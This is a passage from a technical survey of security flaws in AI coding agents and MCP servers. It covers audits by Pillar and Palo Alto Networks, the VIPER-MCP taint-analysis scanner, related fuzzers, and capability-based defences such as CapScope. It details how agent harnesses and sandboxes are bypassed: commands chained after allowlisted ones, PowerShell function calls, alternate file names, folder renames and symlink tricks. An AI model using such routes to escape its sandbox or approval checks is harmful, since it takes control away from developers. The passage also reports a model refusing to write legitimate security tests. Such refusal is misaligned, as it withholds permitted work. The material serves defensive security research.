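Google had partly dealt with the task file by July, when The Next Web, citing Neowin, reported that Google had patched neither flaw. Version 2.1.1 added strict mode's confirmation prompt for `.vscode` four weeks before Pillar's series, although the forum reply to Erick_Joseph describing the prompt does not mention Pillar. A settings list that xfox posted in *Antigravity CLI workspace permission vs. .env permission* shows the same kind of prompt for `.vscode` and `.git` in Antigravity's command-line version. But xfox was complaining that the agent had read another file on that list without asking, which Google could not reproduce.

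There is no comparable sign of a fix for the sandbox profile. Pillar tested build 1.15.8 and reports no fix. Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026) mentions none between 7 October and 9 November, but for most releases it gives only the number of fixes. It is safest to assume that the flaw is still there until Google says otherwise.

### What the remedies would cost

Pillar has a commercial interest in this subject. Karliner (2026), in *Introducing*, announced Pillar's product for securing coding agents five months before the series appeared. Pillar's overview ends by describing a product that records what an agent wrote and which unsandboxed program read it, and it also recommends keeping such records. This does not make the flaws less real, but vendors may have cheaper ways to fix them.

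A sandbox profile that denies everything by default is safer than one that allows everything, but Lisichkin warns that its developers can spend a week chasing unexplained hangs because they forgot to permit some system service. Users may also switch off a sandbox that gets in their way, as DeepakNess did. In *"Agent Non-Workspace File Access" needed for the agent to work*, an Antigravity user gave the agent access to every file on the computer because a narrower setting had broken routine tasks. Of Pillar's seven findings, a deny-by-default profile addresses only the one about Antigravity's profile.

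A product can apply the same principle to writes. A sample configuration from Kiro lets the agent write without approval only in `src` and `tests`. The agent would then need approval to change the configuration files in Pillar's findings, but also to add a dependency or correct the README. This restriction can't make the permitted files harmless, since a coding agent's job is to write code that someone will run. At most, it can stop that code from running before someone decides to run it.

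Requiring approval for files that trigger execution adds little work for hooks and tasks, which rarely change. Python environments are harder, because agents create them routinely and they contain many files. Cohen recommends that the prompt name both the command and the file it came from. Approval also needs to come at the right time. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* recommends Workspace Trust, a setting that stops untrusted folders from running code automatically. But a developer normally decides whether to trust a folder when opening it, before the agent has written anything.

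**A record of who wrote each file** would let the hook engine run the developer's hooks as usual and prompt only for the agent's. macOS already does something similar by tagging files that a sandboxed process creates, and the service that opens applications refuses to run tagged ones. However, some file systems cannot store the tag, and the service treated untagged files as safe, which is part of why the Antigravity profile flaw worked. A safer design would prompt the developer when the record is missing. Because Git does not carry these tags, developers would then get prompts in every newly copied repository, but that is also where caution is most useful. The record has to cover any script the hook calls, since the agent could change the script without touching the hook's settings.

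**Sandboxing the program that reads the file** looks like the best remedy where practical, because it works whatever the file is called and whoever wrote it. An editor that needs only Python's version number can run Python without network access or write permission. Some hooks need more access, for example to post to a team's chat, and a developer could approve those individually. Lisichkin also recommends stronger isolation for the agent, such as a real container. That would make it harder for the agent to escape, but it would not fix the file-based flaws while the editor stayed outside the container and kept running files from the shared project folder.

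## Palo Alto Networks' audit: the same flaws in more than twenty products

Pillar looked closely at four products. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, two researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, manually audited many more and kept finding the same few mistakes. In *Bad Vibes*, their talk at the Black Hat Asia 2026 conference, they listed flaws in more than twenty coding agents and counted over 80 reports to vendors.

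The audit assumes that a prompt injection has already succeeded. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman divide an attack into three stages: reaching the model, getting past the harness's checks and doing damage. Their findings concern the last two stages, so the totals don't measure how often a model would follow planted instructions.

Palo Alto Networks counted each flaw it reported to the vendor as a finding. In the command group, the usual proof was that the agent opened the computer's calculator without approval. For sandbox escapes, the auditors assumed an attacker could already run any program inside the sandbox and looked for effects outside it.

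| Group | What went wrong | Products | Reports | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command checks | The harness approved a command line that also ran something else | 16 | 26 | 7 |
| File access | The agent could change files outside the project, or protected settings inside it | 15 | 43 | 9 |
| Sandbox escapes | A sandboxed command could get around the sandbox's limits | 5 | 13 | 1 |

The counts in the slides are slightly inconsistent. The rows for file access add up to 42, not 43. The lower figure is probably right, because it brings the total for the three groups to 81, and the closing slides mention "81+ reports". Those slides also give a count of 18 CVEs, but the groups contain 17. The abstract in Thinkst's *Bad Vibes* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of security talks, names Amazon Q among the affected products, but Amazon Q is in none of the tables.

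These limitations are minor. A bigger one is that the tables list only products with at least one finding, so they can't show what share of coding agents has these flaws.

### One file, several valid names

Harnesses often use a list of paths to protect the project files that control the agent, such as the settings that specify which MCP servers to start. One check in the slides tested whether the requested path ended with one of three protected names, including that of Cursor's MCP settings file, but this works only if each file has a single name.

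Most agents handle trivial variations, such as an extra `./` in the path, but miss others. Windows and macOS normally ignore the difference between capital and small letters in file names, and a plain text comparison does not. NTFS, the standard Windows file system, can also give a file a second, shorter name so that very old programs can open it. For an ordinary document, the results look like this:

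| Name | Opens the same document on Windows | Matches the original name as text |
|---|---|---|
| `Quarterly report.docx` | Yes | Yes |
| `QUARTERLY REPORT.DOCX` | Yes | No |
| `QUARTE~1.DOC` | Yes, if Windows has created a short name | No |

NTFS can also keep several separate streams of data in one file, which gives the main contents yet another valid address.

Resolving symbolic links is not enough, because none of these names is a link. Comparing files by the identity number that the operating system gives them would be safer, since that number stays the same whatever name a program uses. A new file has no number yet, so the harness can check the folder's number instead and refuse any file name that isn't in its ordinary, full form.

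Gemini CLI's list of sensitive paths is a denylist, so it covers only the names that someone has thought of. Google has dealt with the alternative names one at a time. According to Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Google made the list ignore capitalisation in August 2026 and added a defence against short names in September.

### A protected file in an unprotected folder

Suppose a sandbox lets commands write anywhere in a project except to `docs/plan.md`. A command that can rename folders can still replace `docs` with another folder of the same name that contains a different `plan.md`. This changes which file is at `docs/plan.md` without writing to the protected path.

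Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found this gap in macOS sandboxes, where agents often protect individual settings files in a project that is otherwise writable. The rule protecting such a file has to cover renaming as well as writing, and must include every folder between the file and the top of the project.

Claude Code had a related problem outside the sandbox. When a developer allowed edits, Claude Code also allowed commands that move and copy files within the workspace. It blocked a simple command to move a file onto its own settings, but it didn't block commands that achieved the same result by moving the whole folder or by giving the destination in a form the check didn't recognise. The check depended on how the command was written, when it should have depended on where the file would end up. If a harness can't work out a command's destination, it should ask the developer.

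A third case involved Claude Code's list of writable folders. Before each command, the sandbox resolved any symbolic links in the list and set the command's limits from the result. A sandboxed command could replace a listed folder with a link to another location, and the next command could then write there. This resembles the Codex working-directory flaw, except that the untrusted value came from the disk instead of the tool call. The harness could prevent this by resolving the list once, before it runs any commands, and storing the result where commands cannot change it.

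### File tools outside the sandbox

The typical sandbox in the slides, like Claude Code's, covers only the terminal tool, so the agent's file tools run outside it. Most allowlisted commands also run outside it. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman conclude that, in most cases, the flaws in their first two groups are also sandbox escapes.

The count of 13 escapes therefore understates how often a sandbox fails to contain an agent. The five products in that group account for another 35 reports about commands and files. If most of those also involve getting around the sandbox, the true number is at least twice as high.

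Testing each tool separately can miss these escapes, because some need two tools, such as a sandboxed command that creates a link and a file tool that follows it. According to the slides, following links was not a security issue before sandboxing. That seems to understate the risk, since GhostApproval needed only a repository that already contained the link.

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman advise developers to run the agent in a container or virtual machine. That puts the file tools and the terminal behind the same boundary, so a gap between them matters less.

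### Gemini CLI on Windows: a fix that missed half the language

Gemini CLI had a sensible way to check commands for PowerShell, the more modern of the two Windows command shells. It used PowerShell's own parser to turn the text into a tree, then compared every command in the tree with the allowlist. Using the shell's own parser avoids many mismatches between how the checker and the shell parse a command.

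The check did nothing, however, because a bug made Gemini CLI always start the older shell, cmd. Gemini CLI compared only the beginning of a cmd command line with the allowlist. If the developer had allowed `dir`, which lists the contents of a folder, Gemini CLI also ran any command chained after it.

After Google's first fix, Gemini CLI parsed the line properly and found both commands in a chain. But PowerShell is also a programming language, with access to .NET, Microsoft's large library of ready-made functions. A line can call one of those functions without containing a command at all:

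| PowerShell text | What it does | Commands in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| `dir docs` | Lists the folder `docs` | `dir` |
| `"notes".ToUpper()` | Prints NOTES | None |

Capitalizing text is harmless, but other functions in the library can start programs. When a line combined an allowed command with a function call, Gemini CLI approved the command and ran the whole line.

The parser worked correctly, but Google's code searched the tree for commands and ignored everything else. A safer check would confirm that the tree contains only parts the harness can evaluate, and prompt the developer if it finds anything else. A test based on the first report would have missed the remaining gap, because it would have chained two ordinary commands, which the repaired check caught.

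It is unclear when Google closed this second gap. Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026) list improved validation of shell commands in version 0.41.0, from 5 May, but don't mention PowerShell.

PowerShell syntax can also make a check too strict. In the forum thread *Command allowlist prompting for strange commands*, a Cursor user on Windows had allowed `git commit` but kept getting prompts, and wondered what the "n" in them meant. PowerShell writes a line break inside text as a backtick followed by an n. A reply explained that Cursor's allowlist parser did not handle this syntax, but the only harm was the extra prompts.

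### Gemini CLI after its deprecation

Google has since moved most individual users to another product. *An important update* (Lyalin and Mullen, 2026) announced on 19 May that Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and subscribers to Google's personal AI plans on 18 June. Companies with a licence would keep their access and continue to get updates, and the tool would remain available with a paid API key. Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review* found in October that a free key still worked too, with a small daily limit.

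*Deprecated* can suggest that a program no longer gets fixes. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* gives that impression of Gemini CLI. It covers Plugin4Shell, a flaw found by the security firm AIR, in which four agents requested the reviewed version of a plugin but didn't check that they had received it. According to the article, Google deprecated Gemini CLI instead of patching the flaw, so existing installations will stay exposed indefinitely.

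The dates don't fit that explanation. Google announced the change in May, and AIR told the vendors about the flaw in June. Google may well have left this flaw unfixed, but it has kept fixing others. Releasebot lists new versions up to 0.64.0, released on 14 October. Version 0.58.0, from 1 September, blocks access to Docker's socket in the macOS sandbox. Gemini CLI's team had answered Pillar's report about that socket by pointing to the documentation.

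A company that still uses Gemini CLI should therefore keep updating it. Individuals who switched to its replacement, Antigravity CLI, have a different program, which Lyalin and Mullen say is written in Go and shares its harness with the Antigravity desktop application. A fix or a mistake in the shared harness can affect both products. Google also has to apply what it learned from Gemini CLI's flaws to the new program, because the old checks don't transfer automatically.

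### Quick fixes, slow CVEs

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman earned about $50,000 in bounties from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor. Those companies' products account for 48 of the reports, so the average was roughly $1,000 per report, although some probably earned nothing.

According to the slides, most of the large vendors fixed the flaws quickly but were slow to assign CVEs. There was a similar delay with a separate flaw in Gemini CLI. In automated builds, an outsider could get their own files loaded as the agent's configuration, which ran commands before the sandbox started. Google released a fix in April 2026, but The Hacker News (2026) noted at the time that the flaw had no CVE. GitLab lists its severity as 10 out of 10, the maximum.

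MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) shows that Google reserved a CVE identifier on 17 June and published it a week later. A second CVE appeared on 10 September. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-13745* (2026) links it to the same advisory and describes a project file that could override the setting for Gemini CLI's home folder. The advisory therefore had no published CVEs in May, one in July and two by mid-September, all for problems that Google had addressed in April.

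A late CVE is still better than an unannounced fix, such as the one for Claude Code's host-name flaw. But a company that relies on CVEs to decide which updates are urgent would have had no warning for two months.

Vendors also disagreed with the researchers about whether a flaw is severe if an attacker must first mislead the model. The same argument came up in 2025, when the security firm Tracebit reported that Gemini CLI could run unapproved commands if the line began with an approved one. Google replied, in a statement quoted by SC Media, that its security model centred on sandboxing and that users without a sandbox saw a permanent warning in red. Tracebit pointed out that the sandbox was off by default.

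In August 2026, Novee Security presented flaws in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that a single untrusted GitHub issue could compromise an automated workflow. 송 (2026) reports in *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* that Anthropic responded that Claude Code had worked as designed.

Google used a similar argument to downgrade Pillar's Antigravity findings. But how hard an agent is to mislead depends on its model, which vendors replace every few months, while a gap in the harness remains until someone fixes it. Several of the audited products, including Cline and opencode, let the user choose the model. Their developers can't know how well that model will resist planted instructions, so they have little basis for lowering a rating on the assumption that it will.

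### Why CVE counts cannot rank products

Adding up the three groups gives these totals for some of the products:

| Product | Reports | CVEs, including unpublished ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14 | 3 |
| Cursor | 13 | 3 |
| Codex | 10 | 0 |
| Kiro | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 5 | 0 |
| Roo Code | 3 | 2 |
| Cline | 2 | 2 |

A buyer who looked only at CVEs would prefer Codex or Kiro to Cline, even though the researchers reported ten flaws in Codex, nine in Kiro and two in Cline. The first six products in the table received CVEs for 6 of 57 reports, while the other products in the audit received them for 11 of 24.

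The published CVEs were an even more misleading guide to which products had the flaws, because ten of the 17 were reserved but unpublished at the time of the talk. Of the seven published, three were for Claude Code, three for Cursor and one for Microsoft's Copilot in VS Code.

A CVE exists only if someone requests it and an authorised organisation assigns it, and many repaired flaws never receive one. Snyk's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting Affecting @google/gemini-cli package* (2025) lists the CVE as not available for a flaw that Google fixed in version 0.1.14. Cyera's *From Prompt to Exploit* identifies two more Gemini CLI flaws by Google's internal issue numbers. The scope of a CVE also varies. Anthropic put all eight of RyotaK's command flaws under one CVE, while Google's single advisory for automated builds received two CVEs.

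IDEsaster, the researcher Ari Marzouk's study of many of the same products, led to CVEs for a much larger share of the flaws it found. BeyondMachines reports that the study found more than 30 flaws in over ten products and led to 24 CVEs. That is up to 80%, compared with about 21% in the Palo Alto Networks audit. The two studies looked for somewhat different faults, but a gap this wide must have a lot to do with how researchers and vendors handled the reports.

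The number of reports doesn't rank the products fairly either. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman don't state how long they spent on each product, and they may have tried harder with the famous ones. Claude Code's total also includes four sandbox escapes, which are impossible in a product without a sandbox. The researchers warn that when an agent has few CVEs, the reason is probably not a lack of vulnerabilities. Running the same test cases against every product, as Adversa proposed for command checks, would give buyers a much better comparison.

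## VIPER-MCP: finding unchecked tool parameters automatically

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman audited more than twenty products by hand, but nobody could do the same for the tens of thousands of published MCP servers. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that automatically searches these servers for tool parameters that reach a sensitive operation without a check. They ran it on 39,884 public repositories, found 106 new flaws and confirmed each one with a test on the running server.

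These flaws matter to restricted modes because MCP servers often run outside them. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, does not cover local MCP servers. The harness can refuse a call, but if it allows it, the server's own code is usually the last check on where a path leads or what a command does.

### Following a value through the code

*Taint analysis* follows untrusted, or *tainted*, values through a program's code without running it. If a tainted value reaches a sensitive operation, such as opening a file, without a suitable check, the analysis raises an alert. Programmers call the point where an untrusted value enters a *source*, the sensitive operation a *sink* and the check a *sanitiser*. In an MCP server, the sources are the tools' parameters, because the model fills them in.

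Suppose the `shop` project has an MCP server with a tool for reading the team's notes:

```
1   from pathlib import Path
2   NOTES = Path("notes").resolve()
3
4   @tool
5   def read_note(name):
6       path = NOTES / name
7       path = path.resolve()
8       if not path.is_relative_to(NOTES):
9           raise ValueError("not in the notes folder")
10      return path.read_text()
```

Line 4 exposes the function to agents as a tool. Lines 7 to 9 compute the canonical path and reject it if it is outside the `notes` folder.

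Without those three lines, the tool would still handle every ordinary request, so its developer might never notice the omission. Both versions open `notes/ideas.md` when the model passes `ideas.md`. If the model passes `../README.md`, the version without the check opens the project's README, while the full version returns an error.

| Line | Without lines 7 to 9 | With lines 7 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
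| 5 | `name` is tainted because the model supplies it | The same |
| 6 | `path` is tainted because it contains `name` | The same |
| 7 to 9 | No check | Only paths inside `notes` continue |
| 10 | A tainted path reaches a file read, so the analysis raises an alert | No alert |

More formally, let v₀ → v₁ → … → vₙ be a chain of steps in which each value depends on the one before. Let *S* be the set of sources, *K* the set of sinks and *C* the set of sanitisers. The analysis raises an alert when v₀ ∈ *S*, vₙ ∈ *K* and no step in the chain belongs to *C*.

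Each of these sets can be wrong. The analysis would raise a false alarm if the developer had put the check in a separate function that it did not recognise as a sanitiser. If line 8 compared only the opening characters of the two paths, it would accept a neighbouring folder called `notes-old`, and an analysis that treated any such comparison as a sanitiser would miss the flaw. A list of sinks has the same weakness as a denylist, because the analysis cannot warn about an operation that nobody listed.

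### From an alert to a confirmed flaw

VIPER-MCP covers three kinds of flaw. In *path traversal*, a value points to a file outside the intended folder, as in the notes tool without its check. In *command injection*, a value becomes part of a shell command and changes what the command does. In *server-side request forgery*, a value makes the server contact an address that the caller should not be able to reach, such as one on a company's private network. Sun and colleagues listed 93 sinks for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python.

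VIPER-MCP searches for tainted values with CodeQL, GitHub's engine for querying code. An ordinary CodeQL alert gives a file and a line but not the tool's name, which the later tests need because a model calls tools by name. VIPER-MCP therefore records where every function begins and ends, and picks the smallest function that contains the start of the tainted chain, which would be `read_note` in the notes server. Another query then confirms that the value flows from that function to the sink.

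Next, VIPER-MCP starts the server in an isolated environment and attaches a recorder to each suspect sink. A language model, connected to the server as in an ordinary agent, receives a test request, chooses a tool and fills in its parameters. The recorder shows whether the test value reached the sink. The test uses a model because calling the tool directly would not show whether an agent could trigger the flaw. Models often tidied up unusual values before sending them, which could make a real flaw in the code hard to reach through an agent.

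VIPER-MCP uses a model in another role to judge how far each test got. ShellSieve used an ordinary program for this, which seems safer, although VIPER-MCP's judge at least uses the recorded calls and not just the agent's account of them. In the large scan, a flaw counted only if the test value reached the sink and produced a visible effect.

One of the flaws was in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a computer's desktop and has about 11,000 GitHub stars. One of its tools writes a file to a path that the model supplies. The tool's code inserted the path into the text of a shell command and ran the command with administrator rights inside a container, a flaw nobody could have found by reading the tool's description.

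lanhu-mcp, a server for project messages, took a project number from a web address and used it in a file path. The developers expected a number but never checked for one. The tool's schema required only that the value be text, so a call could satisfy the schema and still open the wrong file.

Sun and colleagues found three common defences in the repositories they scanned. Developers passed arguments to a program separately instead of building a line of shell text, allowed only listed values, or resolved a path and confirmed that it stayed in an authorised folder. The researchers consider separate arguments the strongest defence because there is no shell text for a value to change. But the Antigravity flaw showed that the handler also needs the `--` separator. VIPER-MCP might not detect that the separator is missing, because it accepts shell escaping as a sanitiser and escaping does not stop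 a value from starting with a hyphen.

### Why 106 is a minimum

The scan found 106 flaws in 39,884 repositories, or about one for every 376. This rate is a poor estimate of how common such flaws are, because the scan could miss them at several points.

VIPER-MCP covered only three kinds of flaw, in servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. It did not look for SQL injection, in which a value changes a database query, or for faults in authentication. For a flaw to count, the server had to start in the test environment, which some servers cannot do without an outside service, and the model had to choose the right tool and pass on the test value intact. The total also leaves out flaws that were already public.

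The repositories also don't represent the servers that developers use. The researchers found them by keyword search on GitHub and removed forks and projects that were not servers, but many of the rest probably have few users or none.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reached a very different figure by testing 414 live internet servers in July 2026. Padilla reported 68 flaws, about one for every six servers. The tests covered ten categories, including some that VIPER-MCP does not cover, and did not have to work through an agent. Three days later, 41.6% of the confirmed servers were gone. Padilla's comparison with earlier work wrongly lists VIPER-MCP as having disclosed no flaws, although Sun and colleagues reported all of theirs to the developers.

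VIPER-MCP's total also excludes tools whose purpose is to run commands. These tools are meant to pass the model's text to the shell, so a taint alert would be accurate but would not reveal a coding error. They are still a risk, so a harness has to restrict them or ask the developer before using them. Padilla found 687 tools on live servers that could run shell commands without access controls.

It is not always obvious whether a tool that runs commands has a vulnerability or is working as intended. The list of CVEs includes a server called `command-executor-mcp-server`, presumably because it was meant to run only certain commands but could run others. A tool that offers an unrestricted shell has no such limit to bypass.

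The scan had led to 67 CVEs by the time of the paper. Of the 66 entries in the published list, 34 are command injection, 23 are path traversal, eight are request forgery, and one combines path traversal and request forgery. The paper names the projects but prints placeholders instead of the CVE numbers, so users of those projects cannot use it to look up the fixed versions.

### How good is the comparison with other scanners?

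Sun and colleagues compared VIPER-MCP with two existing scanners on 260 servers, half of which had known flaws. Two security experts had checked the other half and found no exploitable flaws of this type.

| Scanner | False alarms among 130 sound servers | Misses among 130 flawed servers |
|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |
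| VIPER-MCP | 0 | 10 (7.7%) |

MCPSafetyScanner probes the running tools from outside. Cisco's scanner mainly examines the tools' descriptions and settings, so it flagged some tools just for being powerful. Both rivals missed faults that were visible only in the server's code because neither follows values through it.

However, the test set favours VIPER-MCP, which had already discovered 67 of the 130 flawed servers during the large scan. The other 63 came from public CVEs. If VIPER-MCP found all 67 again, its ten misses were all among the other 63, a miss rate of about 16%. That would still be a good result, but it is twice the published figure. The rivals' rates on those 63 servers could also be better than the table suggests, since the other 67 were included because VIPER-MCP had found their flaws.

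VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on the 130 sound servers, in part because it reports a flaw only after a test has confirmed it. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2 or 3%. This uncertainty matters less than it would for a purely static tool, because a maintainer who doubts a report can repeat the recorded test.

The researchers also removed parts of VIPER-MCP to see how much each contributed. Without the step that links an alert to a tool, it found flaws in 85 servers instead of 120. Removing one part that guides the test requests reduced the number to 77, and removing another reduced it to 86. Even the weakest version found more than MCPSafetyScanner's 47, so access to the code probably explains much of the difference between the two tools.

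The choice of model had a similarly large effect. Among the combinations of five smaller models tested, the best found flaws in 88 servers. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to write and judge the tests, VIPER-MCP found flaws in no more than two servers, because the model refused to write security tests. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a server is safe unless the tester confirms that the system can find known flaws with the same model.

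On a sample of 500 servers, the full process took an average of 15 minutes per server, including less than 90 seconds for code analysis. At that speed, scanning every repository one after another would take about 14 months, so a scan of this size needs many machines. For a company checking its own server before a release, 15 minutes is a short wait.

### Earlier and newer systems

Combining code analysis with live tests predates VIPER-MCP. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2023) introduced LLMSmith, which looked for chains of function calls leading to code execution in frameworks for building language model applications. According to slides published by Black Hat (2024), it extracted 44 chains from eight frameworks, and 37 of those chains could run an outsider's code. The researchers counted 15 flaws in all.

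A call chain contains less information than a taint path. In the notes server, `read_note` calls `read_text` whether or not the check is there, so a search for call chains alone would not distinguish the two versions.

In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise LLMSmith for this coarseness. They add that Python programs often select which function to call only at runtime, which makes calls hard to trace in advance. Their system, AgentFuzz, uses call chains to select targets and then tests the running agent. It found 34 new flaws in 14 of 20 popular agents, for which they had received 23 CVEs by August 2025.

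AgentFuzz's reported precision was 100%, 33 times that of LLMSmith, which implies that only about 3% of LLMSmith's reports on those agents were correct. In the frameworks LLMSmith was built for, 37 of its 44 chains had worked. Precision on one collection of software can evidently be a very poor guide to precision on another, so VIPER-MCP's figures may not hold for other software either.

**Agent Audit** (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026, *AGENT AUDIT*) trades depth of analysis for speed. It is designed to check Python code and configuration files in about a second, so a team can run it on every change. It found 40 of 42 flaws in the researchers' own benchmark and raised six false alarms. This result is not comparable with VIPER-MCP's because the benchmark includes exposed passwords and risky MCP settings as well as tainted values.

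Agent Audit follows a value only within a single function, so it can't trace the path if `read_note` passes it to a helper that opens the file. It also counts Python's `isinstance()` as a sanitiser, although `isinstance()` checks only a value's type. A finding inside a tool starts with a confidence of 0.90, and a recognised sanitiser multiplies that by 0.20, which gives 0.18, below the 0.30 threshold for showing the finding. If the notes tool checked only that `name` was text, Agent Audit would probably hide the alert, even though `../README.md` would pass that check.

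ChainFuzzer instead looks for flaws in which the tainted value travels through several tools. One tool might download a page, another might save it, and a third might run the saved file. Analyzing each tool separately misses that the file connects them. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) tested 20 open-source agents with 998 tools between them and confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the agents. Of these flaws, 302 needed more than one tool.

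ChainFuzzer's 365 flaws are not directly comparable with VIPER-MCP's 106, because ChainFuzzer counts a command flaw whenever a test value influences the command a tool runs, which could include tools whose job is to run commands. Its tests also show that a server's developer should not rely much on the model to refuse a dangerous value. Initial versions of the tests succeeded in 18.2% of trials, but altered versions succeeded in 88.6%.

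*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) addresses what an alert means once a scanner has found a sensitive operation. Cui's AgentSecGraph starts from a predefined list of operations, so despite the paper's title, it does not solve the problem of unlisted sinks. It then gathers the surrounding evidence, such as where a value came from and whether the code seems to check it. In the notes tool, for example, AgentSecGraph would record whether the model can influence which file is read. If line 6 used a fixed file name instead of `name`, line 10 would still read a file, but the model could no longer influence which one.

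It found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 repositories and evidence of an outside influence on 41% of them. These are candidates for review, and most are probably harmless. Of 22 behaviours that Cui reproduced, one was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure, while existing protections or conditions of use ruled out the other 20. Cui did not choose the 22 at random, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of vulnerabilities among the rest, but they show why a scanner that reports every sensitive operation would waste a lot of its users' time.

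Researchers can also use taint analysis to look for data leaving a program. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) applied it to 10,655 MCP servers and found leaked access tokens, API keys and unencrypted login details.

### Can a tool's description prevent misuse?

After a flaw is found, the people running a server may have to wait for its maintainer to fix it. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined 53 reported flaws, 43 of them taint-style, in 45 servers. The flaws that were fixed took an average of 37 days, and four of 41 fixes left the flaw exploitable.

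Their alternative, SpellSmith, adds security guidance to the description that helps the model decide when to use each MCP tool, and leaves the server's code unchanged. The guidance covers the risky operation the tool can perform, the parameters that may carry untrusted values, the likely kinds of flaw, and the requests the model should refuse. For the notes tool, it might add that `name` can affect which file the tool opens, and that the model should refuse any name that leads outside `notes`. Only 7% of the 1,856 tool descriptions in the study already contained security guidance.

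SpellSmith can also prompt the model to reconsider a call before sending it. The researchers tested both measures on GPT-4o with 792 malicious requests. The table shows the share of these requests that succeeded at least once.

| Description | Without reconsideration | With reconsideration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| General warning | 28.41% | 1.52% |
| Warning about the wrong kind of flaw | 12.75% | 0.51% |
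| SpellSmith's specific warning | 9.09% | 0.13% |

The last figure represents one successful attack among the 792 requests. Reconsideration alone prevented more attacks than any description alone. A warning about the wrong flaw worked better than a general warning and almost as well as one about the right flaw. Much of the benefit may come from making the model more cautious overall, which could also lead it to refuse more legitimate requests. The study's two measures would not show those refusals because both count successful attacks.

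SpellSmith takes very little effort to add, and it is useful when a developer depends on a server whose code they cannot change, especially while they wait for a fix. But a restricted mode is supposed to work even when someone has misled the model, and a description relies entirely on the model's judgement. The results for GPT-4o may not apply to other models. An attacker who fails once can also try again, whereas a correct check in code gives the same answer every time.

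Some callers never read the description. In Padilla's tests, 91.8% of the live servers did not use OAuth to identify callers. If a server has no other access control, anyone who can reach it can call its tools directly, without a model. The check in lines 7 to 9 of the notes tool would still apply to those calls.

The model also receives only the name `ideas.md`, which looks harmless even if someone has replaced that file with a link to a location outside `notes`. The server resolves the link in line 7 and can then reject the result in line 8.

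Shi and colleagues argue that repairing the code takes a lot of work, citing an average of 204 changed lines. That average may overstate the work, since a few large rewrites could raise it and commits often contain other changes. Some repairs are difficult, particularly for request forgery. The maintainers of Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to text, restricted it to ordinary web addresses outside private networks, but a user pointed out that the check still had gaps. Many path flaws, though, can be fixed in about three lines, as in the notes tool, and a developer can rerun the taint analysis to confirm that the alert is gone.

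## CapScope: checking what a call is entitled to do

The earlier checks mostly examined the text of a call, for example whether a command matched a list or a path led outside the project. A call can pass all of them even if the agent had no reason to make it. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) proposes a different check, in a system called CapScope. CapScope looks for a permission that covers the request, and blocks the call if the agent that made it has none. It doesn't try to work out whether the request is malicious.

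### Ambient authority and capabilities

A program has *ambient authority* when it can act on a resource just by naming it. Coding agents normally have this because the harness runs with the developer's permissions. When the model names a file, the harness can open it, no matter who suggested the name. Security researchers call a program a *confused deputy* when someone with fewer permissions gets it to misuse its permissions. Commands also inherit any passwords and keys stored in their environment. In another part of Goel's small experiment, the unprotected agent accessed such secrets in all ten runs.

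A *capability* is a permission for one kind of action on a defined set of resources. CapScope represents it as a pair (*e*, φ), where *e* is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and φ tests the call's arguments. The capability covers a call if the tool has effect *e* and the arguments pass φ. For reads and writes, φ tests whether the canonical path is inside a given folder. For commands, the harness splits the line into separate commands, and each must begin with permitted words or be a simple search or listing command.

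The harness stores the capabilities outside the model's context and uses them in four steps:

1. Before the agent reads any project file, a separate model call receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary code validates the prediction and freezes it as the *ceiling* for the task.
2. An agent that delegates a subtask requests permissions for the agent that will do it. The harness adds obvious omissions, such as the test command for an agent that runs tests, and drops anything above the ceiling.
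3. Before each tool call, the harness searches the calling agent's own permissions for one that covers the call.
4. If it finds none, it blocks the call and tells the model why. The developer can approve a missing permission, but the model cannot.

A capability (*e*, φ′) is within (*e*, φ) when φ′(*a*) implies φ(*a*) for all arguments *a*. For example, permission to write `src/prices.py` is within permission to write anywhere in `src`. Every capability the harness gives a delegated agent must be within one in the ceiling, so text that the agents read later cannot give them permissions beyond it. Codex lacked this property when the model's working directory set the sandbox's limits.

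The input to the first step cannot be fully trusted, because anyone who contributes to a repository can choose file names. Bouras and colleagues did not test file names that contain instructions. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that no part of a policy should come from a model, since whatever corrupts the model's calls could also corrupt its policy. Hiding the files' contents from the first model call removes most of that risk. Developers could remove the rest by writing the ceiling by hand, but few would do so for every bug.

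### A repair agent and a helper

Suppose a test in `shop` fails because a discount is wrong. The coordinating agent asks a helper agent to run the tests and a repair agent to correct the code.

| Permission | Ceiling for the task | Helper agent | Repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | All of `shop` | All of `shop` | All of `shop` |
| Write | Anywhere in `src` | None | `src/prices.py` |
| Execute | `pytest`, `mypy` | `pytest` | None |

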